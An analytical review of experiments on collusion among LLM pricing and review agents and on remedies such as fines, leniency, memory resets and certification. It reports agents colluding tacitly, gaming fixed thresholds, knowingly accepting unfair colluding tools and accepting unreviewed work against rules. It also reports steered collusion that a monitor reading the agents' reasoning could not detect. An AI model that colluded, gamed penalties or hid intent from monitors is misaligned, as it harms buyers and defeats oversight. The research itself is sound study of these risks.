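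But the enforced version also gave the agents more specific advice. Its notices told firms under review to diversify and stated how many more good rounds they needed. The researchers didn't test these notices without the fines, so the advice may account for some of the improvement. The rules also didn't prevent most agents from offending. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 runs, and the first penalty took effect around the fifth round on average.

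A bigger problem is that the researchers judged success largely by the same things the system punished. Two firms could avoid specialising and still overcharge. If each made 25 units of each product, the price would be 75, compared with about 63 under competition, and each firm would earn 1,500. The run would still fall into tier 0 (no evidence of collusion). The system's check for firms with similar output might catch this scheme, but the reported tiers wouldn't show it. Profits fell by 16%, but fines account for part of that. Average prices would show more directly whether buyers benefited.

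The rules may also discourage efficient production. To avoid a fine for specialising, a firm has to make more of the product that costs it 50, even though its rival can make it for 40. The researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds may encourage agents to game them.

### Penalties that grow with the overcharge

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tested a different kind of penalty in the market that Fish and colleagues used. The sellers ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and had either the profit prompt or the undercutting prompt from the original experiment. The penalty in each round was

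penalty = chance of detection × accumulated overcharge

A seller's overcharge in a round is the number of units it sells multiplied by how far its price exceeds the competitive price. Each round, the accumulated overcharge is 90% of its previous value plus 15% of the latest overcharge. The chance of detection rises when the average price has been high over the last 25 rounds or when it suddenly increases. The agents didn't know these rules and saw only that their profits were lower.

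If both sellers hold the monopoly price, each overcharges its customers by about 16.5 a round, and its accumulated total settles at about 25. The chance of detection is 66%, so the penalty reduces the seller's profit of 34 by about 16 on average. The seller keeps about 17, less than the 22 it would earn by competing.

The study also tested a warning in the prompt that a regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties, and a third seller that set its price at random. The table gives the average prices in the last 50 rounds.

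| Measure | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

With the profit prompt, all seven runs without a measure ended above the competitive price. Six did so with the warning, three with the penalty and none with the third seller. Seven runs are too few to rank the warning and the penalty with confidence.

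This penalty is heavy for severe collusion and light for mild collusion, whereas a flat fine does the reverse. Under the study's formula, two sellers that both held a price of 1.65 would each keep about 27 a round after the penalty, which is more than they would earn by competing. The agents' prices ended up well below 1.65, perhaps because the agents didn't know the formula. A more capable agent might work out the formula from its profits and settle on a price just where the penalty becomes substantial. The regulator in the experiment also knew the true competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

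Idowu and colleagues consider attribution the main difficulty with sanctions. Investigators can rarely trace an AI agent's collusion to particular parts of its network or training, whereas they can often trace a human cartel to particular people. With a penalty based on each seller's own overcharge, they don't have to trace the collusion or decide which agent raised its price first. But an innocent firm whose costs have risen may have to pay.

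Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024) tested a simpler penalty on Q-learning algorithms that set prices for competing platforms. Idowu and colleagues report that the penalty applied when a platform charged more than the market average, and that collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. Two platforms charging the same high price would both avoid it, so the penalty presumably worked by making it costly to raise a price first.

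A fine lowers a Q-learning algorithm's profit, which changes its table of estimated values. A language model that nobody retrains can respond only to what appears in its prompt. In both experiments with language models, the consequences appeared in the prompt almost immediately, as a notice or a lower profit figure. If a court fined a firm two years after its agent colluded, the fine would not change the agent's behaviour unless the firm rewrote the agent's instructions or replaced it.

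### Instructions not to collude

Instructing agents not to collude is easy, but the evidence so far on whether it works is mixed. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents continued to collude tacitly in a Bertrand market when their prompts told them not to. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion.

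Encouraging competition also affects models unevenly. Lee and Park compared two prompts, one of which emphasized competing more. With that prompt, GPT-5's most collusive rounds became less extreme. The score that a quarter of its rounds exceeded on their profit measure fell from 1.02 to 0.48, but its usual price level hardly changed. The same prompt led Llama-3.1 8B to price below cost most of the time in most runs. A regulator that required every firm to use one standard instruction might therefore restrain some models and bankrupt the firms that used others.

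An agent may also fail to recognise that the instruction applies. If it keeps its price at 1.80 to avoid a price war, it has made no agreement and may not regard its conduct as collusion. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered twelve models tools for colluding with another player. Some accepted a tool while acknowledging that it was unfair. The study also warns that an agent may refuse a tool described as unfair but accept the same tool when the description omits this.

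A more precise instruction might work better than a ban on "collusion". However, telling agents to care less about future profits lowered DeepSeek's prices but not GPT-4's, and a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to give its agent such an instruction.

### Leniency and paid reporting

Members of human cartels will report each other if the reward is large enough. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, received full immunity and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues also cite American experience suggesting that paying whistleblowers a share of the fines can greatly increase the number of useful tips. These cases are better evidence that leniency uncovers cartels than that it prevents them, because there is no record of cartels that never formed or that nobody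 reported.

Idowu and colleagues propose giving the largest reward to the first AI agent to report collusion, with smaller rewards for later or partial reports. Each agent would then risk another agent reporting first. They also suggest using agents whose only job is to look for collusion, and offering bounties to ordinary agents that report suspicious behaviour.

They describe a more unusual design by Banerjee (2023), in which a seller in effect reports the cartel by cutting its price. If its rivals then cut their prices to punish it, the platform makes up its lost profit. In the example from the theory of price agreements, the two sellers earn 20.25 each by colluding and 18 by competing. A seller that undercuts by lowering its price to 4 earns 22.50 in the first round. If the platform then tops up its profit to 20.25 for as long as the punishment lasts, the seller earns more by undercutting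 than by colluding, however patient it is, which no single payment can guarantee.

If the threat works, the sellers compete from the start and the platform pays nothing. But two sellers who would have competed anyway could stage a price war to collect the top-ups, which would cost the platform 2.25 a round for each seller it protects. Banerjee also recognises that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect rewards, or might remember which agent reported them and refuse to deal with it later.

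Tests of leniency on AI agents seem to be rare, and Idowu and colleagues describe none with language models. The human evidence may not carry over, because a manager who has met competitors to fix prices knows what to confess, while an agent that has drifted into high prices may not identify its conduct as something to report. An overseer may also have no way to check the agent's account.

An experiment would be fairly easy to run with agents that already form cartels by messaging each other, such as those in Anthropic's pricing game. Researchers could give each agent a way to report the others, vary the reward and the fine, and find the levels at which agreements stopped forming. They would also need groups that had not colluded, to count false reports.

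### Agents that are already colluding

Monitoring deters collusion by raising the chance of a penalty. Idowu and colleagues recommend auditing some agents at random, because agents might learn which patterns trigger an audit and avoid them. An overseer that catches agents colluding must then decide whether to fine them, replace them, erase their memories or change their task.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) compared these options in a setting without prices. Two agents each checked a piece of code and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only if it had seen the other's complete log. The logs were far too long for the channel between the agents, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. Agents earned 10 points for a correct verdict, and most of the work was sound, so they usually scored more by accepting it unseen. Cahyono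 counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted unseen work.

Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and restarted the pair from that point several times with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents then accepted, across 15 saved histories per model.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
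| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Agents told that rewards had ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards ended and both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Naming the violation in the audit message affected GPT-6-Luna far more than the lost points did. The results are less informative about heavy fines, because the penalty only cancelled the 10 points an agent earned by accepting sound work.

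Replacing one agent had little lasting effect while the rewards continued. In half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, the newcomer and the remaining agent were both accepting unseen work within five episodes. Only 2 of 15 pairs did so when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer used another company's model. Rotating AI agents one at a time may therefore only expose each newcomer to the remaining agent's habits.

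The most effective measure was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono removed the limit on message length and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Impossible tasks also played a part in the Hugging Face incident, so overseers have good reason to look for such tasks before designing punishments. In a market, though, the cause of collusion is usually profit, which overseers cannot remove.

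It is also debatable whether Cahyono's agents were colluding, since they may have thought a summary was adequate evidence when the rule demanded something impossible. Cahyono also tried a pricing market and an auction, but new agents didn't reliably compete there, so he couldn't tell whether high prices persisted because of the agents' history. Erasing pricing agents' memories may lower prices only briefly, because new agents can soon reach high prices too.

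Memory also matters for punishment. Idowu and colleagues worry that a developer could escape a ban by changing a model slightly and releasing it under a new name, or that a reset could erase an agent's record of past offences. If an agent has copies, banning one also leaves the others running. A platform could partly avoid these problems by penalizing the firm's account instead of the agent. Similarly, the World Bank bars companies from its contracts for collusion, whichever employees arranged it.

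### Changing the market

A regulator can also make collusion harder without accusing anyone. The European Commission, for example, made container shipping lines stop publicly announcing future price increases they weren't bound to keep. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest delaying or combining the data on rivals' prices, hiding sellers' identities and regularly changing who deals with whom. Keppo and colleagues' results give some support to hiding prices, but these restrictions could also prevent agents from sharing useful information or reporting a cartel.

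New sellers can disrupt collusion too. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile market, where three operators had avoided offering cheap plans until Free Mobile entered in 2012. All three then launched low-cost brands.

The third seller in the DeepSeek-V3.1 experiment picked a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 each round and ignored what the others did. Any third seller should lower prices somewhat, but the two agents priced below even the competitive level for a market with three sellers. The experiment can't separate the ordinary effect of an extra competitor from the disruption of the agents' coordination.

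If the agents kept the prices they set under the profit prompt, an entrant charging 1.47 would sell about 21 units a round and make a profit of about 10. A platform that could obtain the product at the same cost as the agents might run such a seller without a subsidy. But the entrant would have to stay independent of the other sellers. When Keppo and colleagues added a third DeepSeek agent to the market, all three settled on a price of 2.00.

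Online platforms can also try to discourage collusion by changing which sellers buyers see first. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied "price-directed prominence", which gives more visibility to sellers with low prices, and Brero and colleagues (2022) studied other platform rules that discourage collusion. Keppo and colleagues point out that both studies focused on Q-learning sellers, so language models might respond differently.

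A platform can increase the gain from undercutting a collusive price by showing buyers only the cheaper seller, chosen at random if the prices are equal. In a calculation with the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used, the most profitable joint price under this rule is about 1.80, and each seller earns about 28 a round on average. A seller that undercuts slightly gets all the buyers and earns about 55. Without the rule, undercutting the monopoly price raises profit only from 34 to 41.

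But the rule also makes the punishment harsher, since sellers competing for a single place will drive the price down almost to cost. The two effects partly cancel out, so the discount factor needed for collusion rises only from about 0.39 to 0.5. If patient sellers kept colluding, buyers would be slightly worse off than without the rule, because the lower price wouldn't make up for losing the choice between two products.

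The platform could let a seller that cuts its price keep the top place for a while, even if its rival then undercuts it. If a seller that cut its price to 1.60 could keep the place for ten rounds, it would earn about 50 in each of those rounds, and collusion would require a discount factor of at least 0.92. A guarantee of 100 rounds would raise this minimum to 0.99. The sellers might respond by taking turns at the top, so the platform would also have to watch for rotation.

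### Testing agents before they set prices

The governance measures Idowu and colleagues propose include requiring firms to document their models and prompts, keeping the people who profit from an agent away from the controls that monitor it, and releasing agents in stages. An agent would first have to behave well in a simulation, then in a small part of the real market.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that a reasoning agent should need a certificate before it makes decisions in a market. The agent would be presumed to collude unless the firm could show otherwise through its behaviour in realistic simulations. The researchers could steer DeepSeek-R1 agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model couldn't detect the difference by reading the agents' reasoning. They also report early evidence that steering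 an agent towards competition in some situations carries over to others.

Critics could object that simulated markets are too simple to justify such a strict rule. The authors reply that coordination may be easier in real markets because they have stable competitors and predictable seasons. That is possible, but real markets also have new entrants and large customers who bargain, which could make coordination harder.

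The steering result complicates certification. If a firm can make an agent collude without leaving any sign in its reasoning, it could do so after the agent has passed the test. Changing the prompt might have a similar effect, as it did in Fish and colleagues' experiments. A useful certificate would therefore have to cover the model, prompt and settings together, and would lapse when any of them changed. A firm that revises its prompts every week could need a new test every week, and a small firm might find it cheaper to go back to setting prices by hand.
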